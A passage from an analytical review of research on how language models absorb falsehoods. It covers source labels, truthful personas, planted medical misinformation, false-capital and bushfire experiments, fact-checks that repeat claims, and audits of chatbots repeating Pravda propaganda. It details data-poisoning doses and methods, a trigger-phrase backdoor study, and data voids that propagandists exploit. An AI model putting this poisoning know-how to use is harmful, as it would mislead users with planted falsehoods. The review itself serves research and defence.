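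Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) that a model can also learn to treat sources differently based on labels that have no meaning of their own. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Short definitions linked each alias to a name, and each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source labels.

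The researchers first trained the model on definitions of the aliases, together with questions and answers about them. The answers always agreed with definitions that had the first label and never with those that had the second. The researchers then trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, all of them correct. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the first label. The second stage of training didn't reward this difference, so the model must have carried it over from the first stage.

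The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 runs with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and increased with size. It also appeared when the reliable label was right 95 percent of the time. The few false definitions with that label influenced the model's answers more than the few correct ones with the unreliable label. If the same happens with web text, a model would be especially likely to learn the occasional mistakes of usually accurate sites.

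When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly which person an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a new label than on those with the reliable label. They could not explain this result, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that the model learned to trust the reliable label. The model may partly have learned to discount the unreliable source instead. They also tried to recover the label from the model's internal activity while it answered a question, and failed in the standard version of the experiment. The label therefore probably affects how the model stores a fact, and the model does not seem to look up the source again when answering. A developer who wants a model to weigh sources when it answers would need to train it to do so more directly.

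*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that when documents in the prompt conflicted, 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse this preference. The experiment mainly concerns retrieval, because reading documents in a prompt does not change a model's stored knowledge, but it shows that models can give repetition more weight than the source even when both are visible in the prompt.

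### Groups of truthful authors

No single website is right about everything, so a model that relies on sources has to connect those that are accurate on different subjects. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models do this by grouping authors. The BBC and the *New York Times* share habits of style and many factual claims, so a model might learn a common "truthful persona" from them and a different one from sites that spread conspiracy theories. When answering a question, the model would infer from the wording which group is likely to be speaking and answer as that group would.

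If this is right, the question alone should help predict whether the answer will be true. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with questions from TruthfulQA. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it processed each question, before it began to answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of about 65 percent, better than guessing but far from reliable. It also beat guessing within five of the six largest question categories, so it wasn't relying only on the topic.

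They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent, even though the questions concern unrelated facts. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, should not help with a question about climate. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 10 percent. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain.

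The gain may come partly from patterns in the test, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of common misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent. The evidence that a model can generalise falsehood across subjects is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can generalise truth.

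To examine where such a persona could come from, Joshi and colleagues next trained very small models on equations from invented authors who used invented operators. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one version of the corpus, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always the false ones. In the other, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap between authors.

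The researchers also included authors who used only three of the four operators, and tested how the model would continue their equations with the fourth. In the corpus with consistently truthful authors, the model gave true answers for a new author who had been truthful so far, and false answers for one who had not. In the other corpus, it gave false answers even for an author who had been truthful about all three operators. The true meaning of the fourth operator did appear in that corpus, but the model had no group of consistently truthful authors to learn from.

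This suggests that a reliable encyclopedia may help a model even on subjects the encyclopedia doesn't cover, because it helps the model identify what accurate text looks like. A corpus whose sites are each right about some subjects and wrong about others would help less, even if it contained as many true statements. The equations simplify the problem considerably, though. Each equation included its author's name, whereas a model trained on web text usually has to infer the kind of author from the writing. True and false answers were also equally easy to compute, and truthful authors agreed with one another far more than real experts do.

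### Competing facts inside a model

A model trained on contradictory text seems more likely to store both versions than to blend them. In the equation experiments, Joshi and colleagues could read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever kind of author the equation named. They suggest that the model computes both answers and then picks one, which would also explain why a little further training can make a model much more truthful without teaching it new facts.

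Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for competing facts in four larger models (1 to 4 billion parameters). They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that differed only in the university or employer. After further training on this text, the models gave the second version for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people with conflicting biographies, close to the half that frequency matching would suggest. The researchers also trained matching models on a corpus without the second biographies.

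A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which next word it would predict if processing stopped at a given layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the models trained with and without contradictions both became steadily more certain up to about layer 40. Over the last few layers, the model trained on consistent biographies became almost fully certain, while the model trained on contradictory ones became less certain as the second answer gained probability. The conflict also appeared in the final layers of the other three models.

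To find the parts responsible, Pham and colleagues intervened on attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next word. For each person, they selected the 30 heads that most supported the university or employer the model had not chosen, and amplified the signals from those heads fivefold. The models then switched to that answer in 84 to 99 percent of cases. This is strong evidence that the unchosen fact was still in the model and that these heads helped to retrieve it.

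The researchers also searched for attention heads that settle conflicts regardless of the fact involved. They took the heads that mattered for at least half of the people and replaced their activity with activity from the model trained on consistent text. This changed the answer in at most 52 percent of cases, and in only 5 percent for GPT-2 XL. They conclude that a separate set of components probably retrieves each version, and that the wording of the question determines which signal is stronger. If so, a model has no general mechanism that checks two stored claims against each other before answering. However, the search was fairly coarse and left out the other main components of each layer, which earlier research has linked to factual recall.

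Because a model can store two versions of a fact, training on a false one also need not completely remove the true one. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained a model on altered facts, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris. Of the facts it had not previously known, the model later gave the altered answer for 55.6 percent and the correct answer for 7.1 percent. The model may have stored some of those correct answers earlier without being able to recall them, as Calderon and colleagues found for obscure Wikipedia facts, but guessing could also explain such a small share.

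### Scale and realism

The results on coherent errors give some reason to expect the same from larger models. The correct share stayed close to 50 percent from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters, with no sign that larger models were better at rejecting a consistent falsehood. However, Krestnikov ran each condition only twice above 1 billion parameters and trained those models on the equivalent of less than half of their corpus. The largest commercial models have hundreds of times as many parameters and are trained on far more varied text.

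Small models are a worse guide to the effects of style and source, because those effects grew with model size. Current models probably use such cues more than the experiments suggest. The effect on their accuracy depends on how well the cues distinguish true statements from false ones in their training text, which an experiment with invented newspapers cannot measure.

Most of the experiments on style, source and internal conflict also further trained a finished model on a small, concentrated set of documents. In ordinary pretraining, two pages that disagree about an actor's birth year may be billions of tokens apart, and the model may forget much of the first before it reaches the second. The invented facts are also unusually easy to separate. When Pham and colleagues repeated their intervention with conflicting facts about real people and events, the intervention changed the answer in only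 48 to 78 percent of cases. They attribute the difference to the original pretraining text, which had already mentioned the real names in uncontrolled ways.

A false rule in a synthetic corpus also rarely conflicts with anything else the model learns, while many real falsehoods do. The claim that the Earth is flat conflicts with pages about time zones, eclipses and air travel. Krestnikov approximated such conflicts by adding steps that checked the result of a coherent false rule against other kinds of mathematics. The models then favoured the correct solution on 71 percent of problems at 3.5 million parameters and 61 percent at 86 million, compared with 47 and 51 percent without the checks. The only comparison available for this test is with a single false solution, so the size of the preference is uncertain. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, and suggests that models are more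 vulnerable to isolated falsehoods than to ones with many consequences. A wrong birth year for a minor actor contradicts almost nothing else on the web, so the number and style of the pages are almost the only evidence a model has about it.

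## Training experiments with planted falsehoods

In other experiments, researchers plant a known falsehood in the training text and compare the resulting model with one trained without the falsehood.

Doses of false text are hard to compare across experiments because researchers add the falsehoods at different stages of training. In pretraining from scratch, thousands of false articles can be a tiny fraction of the text. Continual pretraining often uses a small corpus written for the experiment, so a similar number of false statements can make up a third of the text or all of it.

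### Medical misinformation in pretraining

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical articles in the Pile and trained models on it from scratch. They used 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. In each field, they had an older OpenAI model write 5,000 false articles on each of ten topics and kept the other ten topics as controls.

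The first models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained only on the original text. For the other six, false articles from one field replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the training tokens. Even the smaller share is large, at about 157 million false tokens. The articles for one field contain only about 30 million tokens, so the model must have been trained on each article roughly five times.

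Medical experts reviewed 5,400 passages that the models wrote, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*. The poisoned models produced more harmful content than the clean one. Some of it dismissed antidepressants as ineffective, and some recommended the blood pressure drug metoprolol for asthma. The poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical topics that none of the false articles covered. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that training on false answers makes a model less truthful about unrelated subjects, but the medical experiment did not test why the harm spread.

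To find the smallest harmful dose, the researchers switched to misinformation about vaccines. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 10 percent of answers contained wrong information at a dose of 0.01 percent, and more than 7 percent were harmful at 0.001 percent. In the best-known comparison, which used 4-billion-parameter models trained on 104.7 billion tokens, harmful content rose by 4.8 percent at a dose of 0.001 percent, or about 2,000 articles. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports the same increase. The 4.8 figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because a relative rise that small would be undetectable in the number of passages people can review.

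The evidence for the widely cited effect at the smallest dose, 0.001 percent, is fairly weak. A summary for physicians by Carew gives a p-value of 0.038, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the researchers tested several doses. The direction of the effect is believable because larger doses did more harm. But I wouldn't treat 0.001 percent as an established threshold, especially for other subjects or much larger models.

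The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. This is partly to be expected, because the benchmarks are multiple-choice exams on all of medicine. Few questions concern the targeted topics, and models this small probably do little better than guessing on many of the rest. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* is more informative because it found that GPT-4o, a far more capable model, also kept similar medical benchmark scores after further training on false medical data.

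Alber and colleagues also tried three remedies on trained models, and none significantly reduced the harm. They told the model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it a relevant abstract from a collection of 23 million, and trained it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. These tests were weak because the models had not learned to follow instructions or to use documents in a prompt, and the retrieval test used only 30 prompts.

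Full post-training might work better, but *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) gives a reason to doubt it. The paper tested models whose pretraining data included text favouring one of two factual answers or one of two products. After post-training, the models still favoured that answer or product on prompts they had not seen.

The remedy that worked checks the model's output without changing the model. GPT-4 extracts each medical claim as a triplet, such as "aspirin, treats, headache", and software looks for a matching triplet in a knowledge graph of 416,302 medical relationships. The software flags a passage if its claims have no match. This method flagged 91.9 percent of harmful passages, and 80.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful.

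Those figures overstate how well the screen would perform in ordinary use. Together with the published accuracy of 78.1 percent, they imply that about 71 percent of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 7 percent of a model's passages were harmful, nearly nine in ten warnings would be false alarms. The screen also can't confirm a true claim that is missing from the graph, so it is likely to be least useful for new or rare treatments.

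### Mixtures of true and false statements

In a web corpus, a false statement usually appears alongside true statements about the same fact. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied this mixture. They paired well-known facts with plausible false alternatives, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, or 78 instead of 79 as the atomic number of gold. Each version appeared in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts. The researchers then continued the pretraining of four models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 of these facts.

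| False share of the training text | Answers that gave the false alternative |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 to 9 percent |
| 50 percent | 27 to 33 percent |
| 90 to 100 percent | More than 55 percent, up to about 64 percent |

According to the paper's abstract, false shares of 50 to 100 percent flipped more than 55 percent of answers, but the detailed results show this only for shares of 90 percent or more. At an even split between true and false, most models gave the false answer less than a third of the time.

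Between 25 and 35 percent of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Of the rest, about 10 percent were false when 10 percent of the new text was false, and a little over 40 percent were false when half of it was. The share of false answers was therefore close to the share of false text, with a small advantage for the truth that could come from the original pretraining. When all the new text was false, roughly one in five of these answers was still correct, so some of the older knowledge remained.

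Individual answers tended to barely change for a long time and then flip suddenly. Common and concrete facts were more likely to flip than specialised ones, so the experiment gives no support to the idea that a model is more likely to retain a fact it has read thousands of times.

Churina and colleagues partly reversed the change without retraining. They ran the original model on the same question and copied one layer's internal activity at the last word of the question into the same layer of the altered model. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8 percent of flipped cases. It worked best in the later layers and less well when the altered model strongly preferred the false answer. The result shows that much of the altered model can still produce the right answer once it receives the right internal signal. The method is of little use as a repair, because anyone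 who has the original model could use that instead.

Training on falsehoods also did more general damage. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell sharply, while further training on accurate text changed them only modestly. In later stages of training on falsehoods, models asked to justify a false answer often produced repetitive fragments. Some wrong answers may therefore reflect a general breakdown of the model rather than the replacement of one fact with another. Scores on TruthfulQA hardly changed, presumably because its questions concern other falsehoods.

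When the researchers asked about the same facts in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they gave unclear answers more often than the planted ones. Gaber and colleagues found that true facts also transferred poorly between languages.

### From a false answer to a false decision

A model may give the wrong capital when asked directly but still use the right one in a task, or the reverse. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, tested this with eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. They continued training each model twice, on corpora that differed only in their added statements. For each targeted country, one corpus repeated a true statement 1,000 times, such as that the capital of France is Paris, and the other repeated a false one, such as that it is Berlin.

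This matched control is better than the usual comparison with the untrained model. A 9-billion-parameter model lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, after training on false capitals. It lost almost as much after training on true ones, a difference of only 0.3 points. Without the control, a researcher could have blamed the falsehoods for damage caused by narrow, repetitive training.

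After the false training, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests, in which they completed a sentence about the country. They then played a game with eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is among a given four of the eight, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits its answers. The correct answers for any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so the rule can correct one wrong answer. The false capital beats the true one only if the model gives false answers to at least three of the four questions that separate them, or to two if a tie-break favors the false capital.

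| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False capital chosen in the game, after true and false training | True capital chosen in the game, after true and false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6%, 5.6% | 88.7%, 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8%, 4.9% | 91.4%, 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4%, 6.8% | 84.7%, 79.2% |
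| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6%, 6.4% | 84.2%, 78.9% |

False choices in the game therefore rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The error correction explains little of this gap, because most of the effect had already disappeared before the rule made a choice. The smallest model picked the false capital 94.5 percent of the time when it chose directly among all eight cities, but favoured the false side only 42.4 percent of the time when it answered a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals. Models trained on true statements favoured the false side about 28 percent of the time.

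The change in the question's form therefore seems to matter most. In the runs whose training text is described in detail, the false statements used only five sentence templates, and the direct tests asked the model to complete similar sentences. A model can learn to finish such a sentence with "Berlin" and still rely on its older knowledge when the fact comes up in another form. I expect falsehoods on the web to affect a model's decisions more than these did, because web pages state them in many ways.

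In a run with 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those cases produced 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one. Before the false training, that model gave the true capital in these cases about 100 million times the per-token probability of the false one. Afterwards the ratio was 1.2, a change that a test recording only which answer is more probable would have missed.

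The models' accuracy fell by more than their choices of the false answer explain. Gemma-2-9B chose the true capital 26 points less often, but chose the false one only 10 points more often. If a model answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin, the rule can give a third city, and the error then looks unrelated to the planted claim.

### A false story without its number

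Tian and Rizoiu also used a false claim from real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, the police had taken legal action against 183 people, some of whom only received a caution, and had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

The researchers continued training a Qwen model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version according to their appendix, on 256,000 tokens. The text included 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76 percent of it. The researchers trained other models on corrected versions of the same passages, or on neutral text in their place. They then asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using prompts that did not mention the false claim.

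After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15 answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately.

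| Training passages | Answers that claimed arson arrests | Answers that gave 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3 percent | 0 percent |
| 183 people charged | 0 percent | 41.7 percent |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7 percent | 41.7 percent |

Each figure comes from only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three training runs. The model learned the false number and the false offence separately. A page that misdescribes an event can therefore lead a model to give false answers even if every number on the page is correct.

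The models also came to give the false number less often, but decisions based on their answers did not improve. When asked how many people had been charged, the models gave the false number, 183, in 22 of 48 replies at an early stage and in 3 of 48 at the end. The researchers then applied two rules to each reply, one checking whether the number was above 50 and the other whether it was above 100. Wrong results rose from 78 to 86 of 96, because many models now said 133, which is also above both thresholds. Models trained on neutral text also often said 133 and were wrong in 68 of 96 cases, so the false posts can account for only part of these errors.

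Models trained on corrected posts did better, with 48 wrong results, but no model reported the right number, 24, at the end, whatever it was trained on. One hundred short passages were enough to teach a small model a false story, but a precise figure seems to need more repetition, whether true or false.

### What correction restores

Leaving a falsehood out of later training is the easiest response when a developer finds it in a corpus after training, but it may not correct the model. Tian and Rizoiu trained models further on text that did not mention the affected countries, and the number of answers giving the false capitals rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The text contained no new evidence that would correct those answers.

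Training on true statements worked much better for direct questions, raising the preference for the true capital to between 96 and 100 percent. Results in the game depended on how the researchers had introduced the falsehoods.

In one version, the earlier training contained false statements in place of all the true ones. After correction, the model chose the true capital on 10.8 percent of boards, slightly worse than chance. A model given the same correction but no false training chose it on 88.4 percent.

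Learning a false statement and then its opposite seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer this kind of question at all. The result should not be read as a hidden belief in the false capital, since the corrected model chose that city on only 25 of 825 boards. It also did badly when the true and false capitals were on the same side, so that either capital gives the same answer. It got 39 percent of these questions right, compared with 86 percent for the corrected clean model. Before the correction, it had chosen the true capital on 81 to 94 percent of boards.

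In the other version, the false statements had appeared beside true ones, as they usually would on the web. After correction, game accuracy fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 percent, and the corrected models did sometimes better and sometimes worse than clean ones. The dramatic failure therefore comes from three runs of one small model in a less realistic design. The researchers had planned nine combinations of model and subject, but in six the models did too badly at the game before any false training. In other models, correction also damaged decisions when there had been no falsehood to correct. It does seem safe to conclude that a correct answer to a direct question is not enough to show that a correction worked.

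Correct information in the prompt was more reliable. Models trained on the false bushfire posts stopped claiming arson arrests when the prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, and none of the 12 answers repeated the claim. This protects users only if a person or a retrieval system supplies the right text.

### Fact-checks that repeat the claim

A model trained on fact-checks can come to believe the false claims they reject. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that presented a false claim and flagged it as false. The rate at which the models believed the claim rose from 2.5 to 88.6 percent. A denial inside the sentence, such as "did not win", prevented the false belief, but a separate warning did not.

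The way the training loss is computed may explain this. Suppose a document warns that the following report is false, then says "Maria Lund won the election". The model still has to predict every word of that sentence, so training raises the probability of "won the election" after "Maria Lund", almost as it would if the document had endorsed the claim. The model could in principle learn to predict the sentence only after a warning, but nothing in the text penalises a more general change, because no document gives a different outcome for Maria Lund without the warning. When a user later asks about her without including a warning, the model repeats what it learned to write after her name.

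If the document instead says "Maria Lund did not win the election", training raises the probability of "did not win" after her name. The probability of "won" has to fall, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one. The model learns the denial as part of what it says about her, so the denial remains even when the warning is absent.

This explanation also fits the bushfire results. The corrected posts described what the police had actually done, rather than repeating the arson claim under a warning. Models trained on these posts rarely generated claims that anyone had been arrested for arson.

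In a web corpus, a fact-checking page may therefore do harm if it quotes a rumour in full and puts the verdict in a headline, a coloured label or a final paragraph. Text-extraction software can make this worse by dropping the label. A page that says "the vaccine does not cause infertility" at each mention should be much safer, and stating what is true would be better still. Anyone counting the pages that support or reject a myth also can't assume that every page rejecting it makes the model more accurate.

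Fact-checks may not generally mislead models. For a well-known myth, many other web pages explain the correct facts without repeating the myth, and these compete with the claim quoted in the fact-check. A model can also learn to rely less on some labels than on others, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues found. The risk is greatest for an obscure rumour, because a fact-check may be the only page about it in the training data.

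### Count or share

How these results apply to larger models depends on whether the danger comes from the number of false documents or their share of the training data. Alber and colleagues assumed that the share matters. TechSpot reports that they projected an equivalent attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles, 20 times the original 2,000 for 20 times as much text. If only the number mattered, 2,000 would still be enough. They did not test their assumption by planting the same number of articles in corpora of different sizes.

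Souly and colleagues (2025), in work by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents compromised models of different sizes, but they tested a behaviour set off by a trigger phrase, not a belief. A false claim about vaccines competes with all the other text about vaccines in the corpus, while a trigger phrase has almost no competing text.

The share of false statements in the whole corpus differs from their share among statements about the same fact. In the capital experiments with the two smallest models, the training text always kept 465 true statements about each targeted country. Adding 500 false ones made 52 percent of the statements about that country false, and adding 1,000 raised the share to 68 percent.

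| Experiment | False share of all training text | False share of statements about the fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues, vaccines | 0.001% | Not reported | Harmful content up 4.8 points |
| Churina and colleagues | 10% | 10% | 5 to 9% of answers false |
| Churina and colleagues | 50% | 50% | 27 to 33% of answers false |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 21% | 52% | False capital preferred in 55% of cases |
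| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 35% | 68% | False capital preferred in 100% of cases |

The studies used different measures, so their rows can't be compared exactly. But the results for capitals are what frequency matching predicts for a nearly even split and for a clear false majority. In both cases, the false statements were a minority of the whole training text, but this did not protect the model.

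The number of false documents alone does not explain the results of Churina and colleagues either. Their full collection has about 700 documents per fact. If these are evenly spread, the training text with a 10 percent false share had about 70 false documents per fact, and the models still gave few false answers. When all the text was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about a twelfth of the training, when they had read only about 60 false documents per fact but no true ones to counteract them. This comparison is rough because the paper doesn't report how many answers had flipped by that point.

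The number of false mentions must still matter to some extent, because a model learns little from a single mention. If the only web page about an obscure person is false, the false share is 100 percent, but the model may not remember the page. A falsehood most likely has to appear often enough for the model to store it, and make up a large enough share of the text about that fact for the model to give it as the answer. No experiment has varied number and share independently across realistic corpora.

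A dose of 0.001 percent of the training data can be a much larger share of the text on a single topic. The Pile mentions the 60 medical topics about 14 million times, an average of about 230,000 times each. If vaccines are about as common as the average topic, 2,000 false articles amount to nearly 1 percent of the mentions, almost a thousand times the share of the whole corpus. Each article was also entirely about vaccines, whereas many mentions are only in passing. The projection of 40,000 articles is therefore reasonable if accurate text about vaccines grows in proportion to the corpus. For a rare drug with 50 pages in total, far fewer false articles might be enough.

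### Planted text and ordinary web error

In all these experiments, researchers put the false documents directly into the training text, whereas real web pages must first be crawled and pass the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this step for text that outsiders post in public discussion areas on other people's websites. They developed a method for estimating how much of this text would remain after crawling and curation, and concluded that posting it is a feasible way to plant text in training data at web scale. But they also stress the need to estimate how much remains. A count of pages in an archive, such as the 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl, is at most an upper limit on the number that reach the training data.

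The planted documents in an experiment also repeat the same false claim, whereas ordinary mistakes on the web are often scattered across different claims. The experiments therefore probably overstate the harm that the same number of ordinary mistakes would do.

The timing of the falsehoods also matters. Churina and colleagues, like Tian and Rizoiu, put them at the end of training, in a short and repetitive corpus that gives a model little chance to forget them. Alber and colleagues mixed their articles evenly through all of pretraining, so their experiment is the closest to real conditions. However, one model wrote all the articles, and they may have shared a recognisable style.

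Some unplanned errors on the real web resemble planted ones. Sites copy a popular myth from one another, and a content farm can publish one mistake on thousands of pages. Old medical advice may be the most serious example. TechSpot notes that PubMed, the main index of medical research, contains articles on treatments that doctors have since abandoned. Articles about such a treatment agree with one another and may outnumber those about its replacement. Because they come from respected journals, a filter that removes unreliable websites would keep them.

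## Tests and case reports of chatbots in use

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a falsehood from its training text or from a page it has just read. The user sees the same sentence either way, but the remedies differ because cleaning the training data does not correct the pages a chatbot fetches later. In several well-known cases attributed to polluted training data, the dates suggest that the chatbot retrieved the falsehood from the web instead.

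### Telling training from retrieval

The most direct way to find the source of a chatbot's false answer is to ask the same model the same question with search switched off. If the false answer persists, the model stored it or made it up; otherwise, it probably came from a retrieved page. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used a related design to compare 15 models from four developers, including some with search, some with advanced reasoning and some with neither. It tested them with and without a curated set of relevant material. As the title indicates, the models needed the curated material to be reliable, even when they could search.

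When testers can't control a chatbot's search, the date a claim first appeared can help show whether the chatbot got it from training or from search. A claim that first appeared after the model's training data ends cannot have come from training, but an older one could have come from either source.

A link to a recent page shows that the chatbot searched, but not that the sentence beside the link came from that page. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about 11 percent of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A few models have a public training corpus, which one can search directly.

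A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood contained in the question. If it accepts the premise of "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", it may give a false answer even if it has no other information about the event.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in 33 percent of their answers. Meduza (2025) wrote that the network's articles, 3.6 million of them in the previous year, had entered the chatbots' training data. But NewsGuard's own report, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), preserved in the AI Incident Database, begins by describing an attack on the data that chatbots retrieve.

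The evidence favours retrieval over training data as the source of the chatbots' false claims. According to United24 Media, seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles. The false narratives dated from April 2022 to February 2025, and the newest are very unlikely to have been in the training data because NewsGuard tested the chatbots within weeks of their appearance. The older ones could have come from either source, and a single percentage for all the narratives cannot distinguish between the two.

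Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a second audit on one day in April 2025 and published it as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* (2025). They used 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and five concerned details found almost only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They gave each chatbot each prompt eight times, four times from Manchester and four from Bern.

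| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Questions | 15 false narratives, each in an "innocent", a "leading" and a "malign" style | 13 prompts |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33 percent | 5 percent |
| Citations of Pravda sites | By 7 of 10 chatbots | In 8 percent of answers |

Part of the gap may come from differences in how answers were counted. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for grouping such answers with ones that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation, and for not publishing its full prompts or coding rules. They also object to NewsGuard's choice of obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards.

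The choice of subjects does not seem to explain the whole gap. The five prompts from NewsGuard's report produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers came from those prompts, their rate of false answers would be only 13 percent. But NewsGuard also tested at least six other chatbots, and the five prompts may have been easier than its other prompts.

Both samples are smaller than they appear. Repeating a prompt reduces the effect of chance but adds no new subjects. For three of the four chatbots, repeated answers differed in only 3 to 4 percent of cases, so the 416 answers provide little more information than asking each chatbot the 13 questions once. NewsGuard's 450 answers concern only 15 narratives. Both teams started from claims they already knew to be false and in circulation, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often an ordinary user receives propaganda.

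### Data voids and manipulation

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots they tested cited Pravda because of data voids, an idea that researchers first applied to search engines. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda came from the ten narrow prompts, not the three about widely debunked claims. On this account, a chatbot gives a user Kremlin disinformation only when the user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail.

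This explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers used Pravda links to support the claim. About 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or accepted the wording of the question. The researchers built the prompts from false claims, and chatbots that go along with the same suggestive prompt will agree with one another even if they share no source. This weakens the researchers' view that several chatbots are unlikely to make up the same falsehood.

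Answers that didn't endorse a claim could still mislead. Of the 30 such answers with Pravda links, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports".

Manipulation and data voids are also compatible explanations. A network that publishes on every subject will succeed first where nobody else has written, which is the pattern in the audit. Counting links cannot detect the slower route, in which models learn falsehoods from the Pravda pages in Common Crawl, because chatbots repeat what they learned in training without a link. The audit therefore gives good reason to doubt the 33 percent figure, but little information about training. Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, agrees about the voids, although he is NewsGuard's co-chief executive.

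Propagandists can also create a void by attaching a false story to a name that few people write about. Lawfare describes false stories that the Ukrainian president used stolen aid to buy the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht called My Legacy. Accurate pages would rarely mention such a name together with his, so a search for both is likely to find the false story first. Several chatbots in a NewsGuard test repeated these stories and cited Russian propaganda sites.

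### Live search and the end of refusals

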